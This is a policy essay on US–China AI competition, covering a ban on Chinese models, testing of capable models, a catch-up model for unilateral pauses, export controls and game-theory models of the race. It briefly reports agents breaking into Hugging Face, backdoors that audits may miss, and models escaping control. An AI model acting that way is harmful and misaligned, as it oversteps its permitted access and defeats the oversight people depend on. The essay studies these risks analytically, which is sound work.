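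Better enforcement at home hardly changes the result. Even if inspectors found every Chinese model in American infrastructure, a ban would reduce total risk by 7% instead of 6%. The result depends much more on the share of risk that someone assigns to hidden faults. Senator Cotton, who worries about backdoors that audits can't find, might put that share at 30%. With the other shares reduced to keep the sum at 100%, a ban would then remove about a quarter of the total risk. Much of the disagreement between Cotton and Amodei is about the size of this share, which public evidence doesn't settle.

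A ban would also matter if it removed half of the misuse risk instead of a twentieth, because the total would then fall by 24%. But that would require cooperation from cloud companies and download sites around the world, and probably from the Chinese government, since Chinese developers would otherwise keep publishing new weights.

The fractions can also be negative. If faster progress in American laboratories raised the risk of losing control there by 24%, the ban would have no net benefit. The same would be true if defenders lost so many useful tools that misuse became 10% more likely instead of 5% less likely.

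The formula treats the routes as separate and adds them up, which works well enough while each probability is small. It also counts only a ban's effect on risk today. The best arguments for a ban concern its possible later effects on Chinese developers, negotiations and American safety rules.

### Revenue, influence and leverage

A ban would keep American money away from Chinese developers. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If Amazon or Microsoft offered K3 to its customers under such an agreement, Moonshot could spend the fees on training its next model.

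Losing these fees would hurt, but perhaps not much. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China report that leading Chinese developers already run heavy losses, which they sustain with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Beijing could replace the missing American money if it cared enough. Computing power is harder to replace, so limits on it, such as the November rule on remote access described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), affect training more directly. If a ban slowed Chinese laboratories enough to remove a tenth of their loss-of-control risk, the total in the table would fall by 9% instead of 6%.

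The argument about influence is partly about propaganda. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that each new Chinese model CAISI tested followed the party line more closely than the last, even in English. This is a political harm, but not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Dependence could matter more, because an American government whose companies relied on Chinese models might hesitate to confront Beijing over a dangerous one. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

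The United States could also use access to its market to bargain. MacCarthy thinks Washington would have more leverage in talks with China if every model, foreign or domestic, had to follow American safety protocols before entering the market. The ozone treaty used similar leverage by restricting trade with countries outside it. But a restriction gives leverage only if it can be lifted. If the United States bans models merely because they come from China, a developer such as Moonshot gains nothing by making its models safer. To stay credible, a threat must also eventually be carried out. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designations in July, but by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

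China could retaliate by restricting exports that American industry needs, as it did with rare earths in 2025, or by no longer publishing its best models. It can hardly retaliate by shutting out American models, since it has never approved them.

This last kind of retaliation would deprive American businesses and defenders of new Chinese models, but it would also deprive criminals everywhere of them. It would therefore reduce the risk of misuse more than the ban that provoked it. However, outsiders would know less about what Chinese laboratories could do, because foreign researchers can examine an open-weight model for as long as they like but may never see one that a laboratory keeps private.

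### Leakage from domestic safety rules

The argument from leakage is better. If Congress required American developers to test their models thoroughly, delay risky releases and refuse dangerous requests, their products would arrive later and be more annoying to use. Some customers would switch to Chinese models that lack these restrictions, and the American companies would lose business without making the country much safer.

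The difference in restrictions can be large. In one set of CAISI tests, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Legitimate customers do switch to less restricted models, as Hugging Face did when it had urgent work.

Leakage can weaken a domestic rule. Suppose the rule halves the risk from each customer it covers. If 30% of customers leave for unrestricted foreign models, the rule removes 35% of the risk instead of 50%. It removes even less if the foreign models are more dangerous than the domestic ones were before the rule. American developers would also have a strong argument for repealing it.

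A ban suits this problem well because the customers who would leave are mostly ordinary companies that would obey it. So anyone who wants strict safety rules for American developers has a reason to want some limit on foreign models too.

The limit need not depend on where a model comes from. The European Union faces the same problem with its carbon price, which could drive steel and cement production abroad. It responds by charging importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, rather than by banning foreign steel. The equivalent for AI would be to hold Chinese models to the same safety rules as American ones. But in August 2026 the United States had few such rules. MacCarthy reported that the administration's safety review was voluntary and apparently excluded all open-weight models, including American ones.

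Rules based on origin are also hard to apply to modified models. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban would also affect many small companies. In a survey Schnapper-Casteras cites, nearly half of the founders in the network of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, used open-weight models in their products. A ban by origin would still miss an American open-weight model that was just as good at hacking.

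Supporters of a ban can reply that a model's origin is also evidence of risk. When the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky's antivirus software, it cited Russian law, which could compel the company to help the intelligence services however well the product worked. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese model in a power station, because testing may not reveal a backdoor. It doesn't apply to a criminal's request for help with a virus, because the criminal only cares whether the model can help.

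### Testing every capable model

The main alternative to a ban is to test any model above some level of ability, whoever made it, and to keep it off the market if it fails. Amodei and MacCarthy both support this. Rostoum, who calls the ban the only indefensible position in the debate, thinks Anthropic and the defenders of open models hold fairly similar positions.

Under the testing scheme in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban*, testers would check models for dangerous ability in hacking and biological weapons and for signs that they could escape human control. Testing would continue after release, and regulators could withdraw a model if a new flaw appeared. The proposals that Amodei welcomes would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. One bill would put CAISI in charge of a network of approved auditors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers an industry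 body like the one that supervises American brokers.

Regular testing at CAISI, including of Chinese models, would need only modest funding, which *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates at $60 million a year. Delays have been more political than technical. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also cannot make its standards binding. Cloud companies might adopt them voluntarily at first, and federal contracts could later require them. These companies currently disclose very little testing. Microsoft is the only large provider that has said it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate such models.

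Tests of open-weight models can show what an attacker would get if testers remove the refusals before measuring what the model can do. An open-weight model that is dangerous in that state fails the test, even if it refused harmful requests before. Testing this way answers the common objection that such tests are pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies to the objection that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, but testing the stripped version is a better reply.

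If a model fails a test, someone still has to keep it from spreading, and an American agency has no power over downloads abroad. A ban has the same problem. The agency will also never see a model that a laboratory builds only for the Chinese army. And testing a model before release is too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented numbers again, that American testing removes 10% of the misuse risk, 10% of the loss-of-control risk in American laboratories and half of the risk from hidden faults, since testers would miss some of them. With the shares in the table, total risk falls by 9%, somewhat more than under the ban. Adding a narrow ban on Chinese models in critical infrastructure would remove more of the hidden-fault risk and raise the total reduction to 10.5%. If China required the same tests before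 its own developers published anything, the reduction in misuse risk might rise to 40%, and loss-of-control risk in Chinese laboratories might fall by 10%. Testing in both countries, without the narrow ban, would then cut total risk by 24%, and most of the extra benefit would come from Chinese companies not publishing dangerous weights.

Amodei also concludes that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. Amodei thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Rostoum agrees that a government so invested in its own survival is unlikely to release a pathogen it can't contain. Agreement on hacking would be harder, because both governments want to use many of the abilities they would have to keep from criminals.

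## Slowing down alone while the rival continues

A ban on Chinese models does not reduce the risk that an American laboratory loses control of its own system. The United States could reduce that risk by making its developers slow down or pause. The usual objection is that China would use the time to take the lead. The strength of this objection depends on how much time China would need. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, analyzes this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) with a model of one leading and one following country.

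### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In the model, the follower's own research adds *a* points of capability a month. The follower also advances through diffusion, picking up what the leader has already discovered, for example by distilling the leader's models or adopting its algorithms. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the gap *G* each month, so the follower gains *a* + *δG* points a month in total.

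If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G)$$

Starting from a gap of $G_0$ at the moment of the halt, the gap *t* months later is

$$G(t) = G_0\,e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}\left(1 - e^{-\delta t}\right)$$

The gap reaches zero at the catch-up time, the number of months the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped:

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

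The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research.

Suppose diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month (*δ* = 0.1325), and choose the scale so that the follower's own research adds one point a month. A follower that has been keeping pace with the leader at 4.9 points a month gets the other 3.9 from diffusion, so the gap is 3.9/0.1325, or 29.4 points. At that pace, the follower is six months behind. But if the leader stops, the follower needs ln(4.9)/0.1325 months to catch up, or about twelve.

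| Months after the halt | Gap left (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 4.9 | 80% |
| 3 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 6 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 55% |
| 9 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |

The follower slows down because it has less and less left to copy. It covers the first 20 points in six months and needs another six months for the last nine points.

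Gan inferred the value of *u* from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. Its *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. With a six-month lead, a one-year catch-up implies that diffusion supplies about 80% of China's progress. The figure is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

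Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. *America First*, an essay on Substack, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models can publicly do, which is close to the same thing. The share would greatly affect how long an American lead lasts. If China made all its progress through its own research, a six-month lead would last only six months. The lead may be shorter, since the public models of late 2026 suggest three or four months in general ability. If diffusion still supplied 80% of China's progress, a lead of three and a half months would give a catch-up time of seven months.

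### Slowing without stopping

A leader could also slow down to some steady speed *ν*. The gap then drifts towards

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, the follower never catches up, because diffusion fades out before the gap closes. If the leader advances more slowly than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the final milestone first.

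In the worked case, the leader eventually loses its lead if it advances by less than one point a month, about a fifth of its original speed. At half its original speed, it stays ahead indefinitely, but its catch-up time falls from twelve months to under seven, so it could no longer halt for long later without losing the lead. At a tenth of its original speed, it loses the lead after about 16 months.

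In a fuller version of Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. The leader can then stay ahead while using less than 1% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. The follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full pace when both have the same capability. However, a leader that only just stays ahead takes almost four years to finish, and a less careful follower is close behind it for much of that time. The simulated chance of a global catastrophe in this case is about 70%, so a leader can keep its lead without making the world much safer.

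### What a pause does to the risk

The simulations run from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The danger comes partly from using capable systems and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both risks. The follower starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast as a leader at full speed.

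If both countries race, the simulated chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its research computing into safety work, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months. The results are similar because the leader finishes first either way, with an extra year of safety research. When the leader pauses alone, the follower has only caught up by the time the leader restarts, and the leader can then use all the computing power it accumulated during the pause.

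Most of the benefit depends on that safety work. When the leader uses all its computing to serve customers during the pause, the risk falls only to 71%. This is close to the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, which would require companies to use all their computing for customers. The group likes this rule because it needs little preparation, but sees it as a stopgap and would also allow safety research if regulators could tell it apart from capability research.

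The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, but both countries could pause together for 24 months, which would reduce the risk to 7%.

These results depend heavily on how the danger ends. Gan's main simulations assume that it ends everywhere once the first country reaches the final milestone, for example because the winner intervenes defensively. If both programmes run to completion instead, the 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe rather than 7%.

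| Policy | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of computing, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Three quarters of the danger in the leader's own full-speed programme comes in the second half of the climb in capability. If the danger ends when the leader reaches the top, the follower never completes that half. If it doesn't, the follower also reaches the top, with much weaker safety knowledge, and the leader's caution has protected the world from only one of two dangerous programmes. The 12-month pause does better than the limit on research under the first assumption but worse under the second, partly because a slower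 leader gives the follower more time to learn about safety.

The assumption is demanding because the winner would have to stop or contain the programme of a nuclear-armed rival, or build defences good enough that an accident there no longer mattered. RAND describes a related disagreement among economists about whether the first country to build artificial general intelligence could keep its advantage permanently or would lose it as rivals invested and imitated. If rivals can catch up, it is harder to see why the danger would end once the first country succeeded.

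The leader can reduce this risk by sharing what it learns about safety. Suppose both programmes run to completion. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a risk of 62% instead of 94%. If the follower keeps its own slower safety programme but adopts half of the leader's progress, the risk is 47%. A country that expects its rival to continue therefore has good reason to publish its safety research.

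These percentages rest on inputs that Gan calls illustrative, so they are not forecasts. The most important input, a 75% chance of catastrophe if a single country develops AI at full speed, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members say they are highly uncertain about it. Other inputs also affect the results. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk that remains after the leader's best pause alone rises from 29% to 49%.

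Real pauses can also fail in ways the model leaves out. The LessWrong essay *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly run pause could use up the lead and the political will for a second attempt without making anyone safer. Unused chips would pile up during the pause and could make progress more sudden once it ended. In Gan's simulations the extra computing power helps the leader finish first, but it may also make the restart harder for a government to control.

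### Domestic limits that can backfire

The AI Futures Project offers several alternatives to a pause. The government could require each leading company to use at least 70% of its computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave 5% for capability research. It could forbid companies to automate AI research with any model less than about nine months old. Or it could set a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors with inside access judge whether each company stays below it. The group thinks a well-run ceiling would work best because it would slow companies most towards the end, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research.

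Gan finds that slowing down late can do harm if the rival keeps racing. The risk ceiling raises the simulated global risk from 80% to 97%, and the rule about older models raises it to 87%. The risk from the leader's programme, considered alone, falls from 75% to 65% under the ceiling and to 68% under the rule about older models. But the follower catches up just when both countries' systems are at their most dangerous. Under the ceiling, catastrophes that start in the follower's programme account for 47 percentage points of the global risk, up from 13 in the race. The fixed limit on research spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41%.

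This is a good argument against applying a rule designed for one country to a race between two, but a weaker argument against risk ceilings in general. The ceiling raises the risk only if the danger ends once the first programme finishes. If both programmes run to completion, the risk is about 99% with or without the ceiling. The simulated ceiling is also fixed, while the AI Futures Project would relax its threshold if China sped up.

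### Slowing the rival as well

A government that wants more time can try to slow the follower. In the simple version of the model, cutting the follower's own research by 1% lengthens the catch-up time by 1% of the raw lead. Cutting diffusion by 1% lengthens it by 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a six-month raw lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, the two effects are equal, and a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

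The fuller version gives these estimates for larger cuts. The last column assumes the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing the lead.

| Change for the follower | Catch-up time | Global risk after the longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

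Chip controls mainly reduce the follower's own research, while limits on distillation reduce diffusion. Gan does not model what either would cost or whether a government could achieve cuts this large.

**Chips.** The case for chip controls is that computing power is China's main weakness. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China invests heavily in energy, talent and computing but meaningfully lags only in computing, because it can't make enough AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's computing power at about ten times China's, with the gap growing. Anthropic argues that China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips.

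But China still gets a lot of computing power despite the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) collects several estimates. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres across Southeast Asia, and research from the Institute for Progress suggests that such remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing. The two estimates may count different totals, so adding them would be risky. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 requires a licence to ship top chips to foreign data centres that serve large Chinese clients, but it doesn't require one to rent out the chips. A bill that would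 do so passed the House 369 to 22 in January and was still waiting in the Senate in early December.

Washington has also loosened the controls deliberately. From October 2022, it refused licences to export advanced chips to China by default. In December 2025, President Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue, and officials have since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to companies including Alibaba and Tencent. Legal sales on that scale could matter as much as smuggling.

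Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think export controls have backfired. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and they suspect that the controls pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry and give its models away. This may be partly right, since Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 in order to create demand for Chinese chips. But a great deal of American computing power was still reaching China while the gap narrowed, so the period is a poor test of tight controls, and China might have caught up faster without any controls.

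In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. The company thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but no further. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, it projects an American lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closes loopholes in chip controls and curbs distillation.

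Gan's estimates suggest more modest gains from any single measure, at least in the short run. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and distillation is only one kind of diffusion. Chinese researchers can also read American papers and hire people who have worked in American laboratories, so a company that blocked every fraudulent account might not stop most of the diffusion.

**Access to models.** On June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department tried a much blunter restriction, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. By July 1 the government had reversed its decision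 on Fable 5. Lawyers dispute whether using a model on an American server counts as an export at all (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Competitors took advantage of the order. The day after it was issued, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and a Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The order can't have caused Zhipu to build GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes much longer than a day, but it gave customers a reason to want one.

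The order was also poorly suited to slowing China. American AI companies already did not officially serve Chinese users, and people who run thousands of fake accounts will also lie about their nationality. The order shut out many customers in friendly countries and many of American companies' own engineers, since up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. Keeping honest foreigners away for a few weeks would hardly change *δ*. To change it, a government would need to help companies identify distillers and keep them out for months or years.

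### Does regulating at home give up the lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI now does much of the work of building the next AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk while preserving the United States' lead.

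Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting harms that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that the administration sees AI as a central contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible to stay ahead. Congress was too divided to act on its own.

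The opponents have a serious argument, because a lead of a few months is easy to lose. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that who wins the race matters most. If an advantage in AI can become permanent, a mistake here could never be corrected. Even on Gan's fairly generous numbers, the United States could halt alone for a year at most, and it might not solve the safety problems it had stopped for in that time.

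Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the argument is factually wrong because China already regulates AI. It adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. More than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, and the industry still grew quickly. They also take Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 as a sign that it isn't racing to build general AI regardless of the consequences.

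This evidence shows that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry, but it is much weaker evidence that China would slow the development of dangerous models. The Chinese review applies only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train any model it likes in private. A government that expects a long race might well turn down foreign chips now in order to have its own later.

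How much a rule slows the leader depends on what it restricts. Safety tests before release need not slow a company's internal research, so they need not reduce the leader's speed *ν*. They may even protect the lead, since Chinese developers can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use. *America First* makes a similar argument for coordination among American laboratories, though its author admits that this is speculation. A company loses revenue while it waits, which could eventually leave it with fewer chips. But the case that a few weeks of testing would give China the lead is much weaker than the case that a year without training would.

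Limits on development could also prevent accidents inside the laboratory, but they give up some of the lead, so their supporters have to show that the benefits justify the loss. The AI Futures Project thinks they do. It argues that China might follow the American example because it wants safe AI too, and that if it doesn't, American regulators will at least have gained experience they could use in a later agreement. The group also doubts that racing would protect the lead, because American companies can't yet keep a determined foreign state from stealing their models. A company that paused its research and quickly improved its security might end up further ahead.

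In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the United States should slow down while keeping up pressure on China through export controls and seeking an agreement with it. He rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026), Chinese state media had already called the September proposal a strategy of containment. Keeping the export controls makes that accusation easier to believe.

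If China continued, the AI Futures Project would want the United States to speed up again before losing its lead. Washington would then need to know how close China was. Public models are an unreliable guide, because a Chinese laboratory about to catch up could withhold its best model.

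## When each state prefers restraint to racing

A government considering holding back has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to guess too. Game theory studies choices like these, where each side's result depends on what the other does. Most game-theory models of the AI race reduce it to two states that each choose between holding back and advancing.

### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken

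A state's payoff is C if both hold back, T if it alone advances, R if both advance, and S if it holds back while the other advances. T stands for temptation and S for the sucker's payoff. The order of the four payoffs determines which game the two states are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > C > R > S. If the rival holds back, a state gains by advancing, because T is greater than C. If the rival advances, the state still gains by advancing, because R is greater than S. Both therefore advance, and both do worse than if they had held back together. Explaining this to the two governments doesn't help, since each would still gain by advancing.

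In a stag hunt, a state prefers joint restraint even to advancing alone, so C > T > R > S. The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. A state now does best to hold back if the other does, but it still does best to advance if the other advances. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Either both states hold back, or both race because neither trusts the other, which is why some writers call the game a trust dilemma.

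In chicken, a race is the worst result, so T > C > S > R. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Similarly, a state wants to advance if its rival will give way, and to give way if its rival will advance. The expected outcome is that one state advances and the other gives way, but the game doesn't determine which. Each government therefore has a reason to look reckless, and both may advance because each expected the other to give way.

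*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of strategic scenarios, matches races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. These pairings are a reasonable first guess, but a race for capability can be any of the three games, depending on how dangerous the two governments think it is.

### How beliefs about danger change the game

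Gan gives each payoff a formula:

$$
\begin{aligned}
C &= (1-p_0)(Y+Z/2)-d \\
T &= (1-p_1)(Y+Z)-c \\
R &= (1-p_2)(Y+Z/2)-c \\
S &= (1-p_1)Y-d
\end{aligned}
$$

*Y* is the value a state places on surviving, apart from any power over its rival. *Z* is the extra value of strategic control. The two states share control equally if both hold back or both race, but a state that advances alone gets all of it. A state loses *c* by running an active programme and *d* by pausing. The chance of catastrophe is $p_0$ if neither state advances, $p_1$ if one does and $p_2$ if both do. Both states lose *Y* and *Z* in a catastrophe.

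Gan's example sets *Y* = 1, *Z* = 4, *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.2 and $p_0$ = 10%. Joint restraint then has a payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs depend on the two remaining risks.

| Risk if one advances | Risk if both advance | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 35% | 40% | 2.5 | 2.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 60% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
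| 35% | 60% | 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma throughout and works out only the top row. The other three rows vary Gan's example by changing only the two risks.

A government that expects its rival to hold back compares mutual restraint (C) with advancing alone (T). With these numbers, it prefers restraint once the risk from a lone advance exceeds 34%. A government that expects its rival to advance compares staying out (S) with joining the race (R). Joining regains half of the control but adds the danger of a second programme. If a lone advance carries a 20% risk, staying out is better once the risk from two programmes exceeds 53%.

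Cooperation can be much harder in one stag hunt than in another. In the stag hunt in the table, a state gains only 0.05 by holding back with its rival instead of advancing alone, but loses 0.55 if it holds back and the rival advances. It should therefore hold back only if it is at least 92% sure that the rival will too. A government that is only 80% sure may therefore race, even if it prefers joint restraint to every other outcome. If the risk from a lone advance rises to 40%, the same as the risk from a race, a state needs to be only 67% sure.

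Chicken can also end in a race, the outcome both states like least. If neither state can predict the other, the payoffs in the table have an equilibrium in which each advances with a probability of 78%, so they race about 60% of the time.

### The claim that racing is inevitable

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control treaty on superintelligence would be extremely unstable. He reasoned that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, and would be too tempted to break out of the treaty. Hunter Ash went further, writing in a 2026 post that "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that on the view of people who worry about AI safety, building a superintelligence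 is the same act as firing it. If a rival builds one in secret and controls it reasonably well, Ash argued, it is too late to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

Dasdan (2025) states this view as a theorem in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. The theorem covers games in which several independent actors can harm one another through their choices. Universal acceleration is the only Nash equilibrium in such a game if each actor does better by accelerating no matter what the others do, all of them would prefer joint restraint to a race, and nobody can enforce an agreement.

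The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the condition that advancing is always better, so it applies to AI only if AI meets that condition. Dasdan considers two cases. If competitors hold back, an actor that accelerates gains a decisive advantage. If they accelerate, it must do the same or become obsolete. In neither case does Dasdan account for the chance that the accelerating actor causes a catastrophe and loses everything.

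The paper later argues that even a likely winner should dislike the race, because the winner will probably deploy an unsafe system that it cannot yet control, which makes the expected value of winning negative. But if so, a state has no reason to advance while its rival holds back. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is large enough to make a race worse than joint restraint but small enough to leave a lone advance attractive. In Gan's example, where a race carries a 40% risk, this is true while the risk from a lone advance is below 34%.

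In a revised version, Dasdan calls it plausible, rather than established, that acceleration is always better, and accepts that the race is a coordination game in some models. Dasdan is also more cautious there about the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine alone produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, which shows how fast rivals can escalate when their survival is at stake. But the two countries had no agreement to limit drones, so the war doesn't test whether such an agreement would have held.

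The stronger argument that a race is inevitable is about trust. Even in a stag hunt, where each state prefers restraint if the other also holds back, a government that suspects its rival of running a secret programme will want one too. Ash and Aschenbrenner are right that this is a serious problem. Inspection and a credible response to secret programmes could reduce it, but not if both sides simply prefer to race.

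### Models in which restraint pays

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman produced the first formal model of how competition erodes safety, in which teams skimp on precautions to finish first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled how uncertainty about each other's capabilities affects what rivals invest in safety. Both models explain how a race becomes reckless better than they explain why a state would stay out of it.

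Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that usually justify a race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first. They infer that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma and that cooperation is achievable. The danger of war may be most immediate in Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

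Whether a state prefers restraint depends heavily on whether it puts survival first. In Gan's example, survival under a rival's control is worth 1, and full control adds 4. If *Y*, the value of that survival, is 10 instead, the risks in the top row no longer produce a prisoner's dilemma. C becomes 10.6 and T 10.4, while S becomes 7.8 and R 6.4, so a state does best by holding back whatever its rival does. Gan says no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*. Two people who agree on every probability will therefore get different games if only one of them would rather risk extinction than live under the other country's dominance.

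*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, answers Ash with a simpler model. If nobody builds a superintelligence, nothing changes and each side's payoff is zero. If someone builds one, it escapes control with probability *q*. Winning safely is worth *W*, and doom costs *D*. A state whose rival holds back then does better to hold back too if *q* is greater than

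$$q^* = \frac{W}{W+D}$$

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, which is close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because that matters only if the rival advances. So fear of losing can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can make a state distrust its rival.

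The essay's model never produces a game of chicken, because disaster depends only on whether the winner controls its AI. A second racer adds no danger, so once the rival is racing, a state loses nothing by joining in. If a second careless programme adds danger, as in Gan's formulas, a state may prefer to stay out. Shared safety research could therefore affect which game the two countries play, as well as how likely a disaster is.

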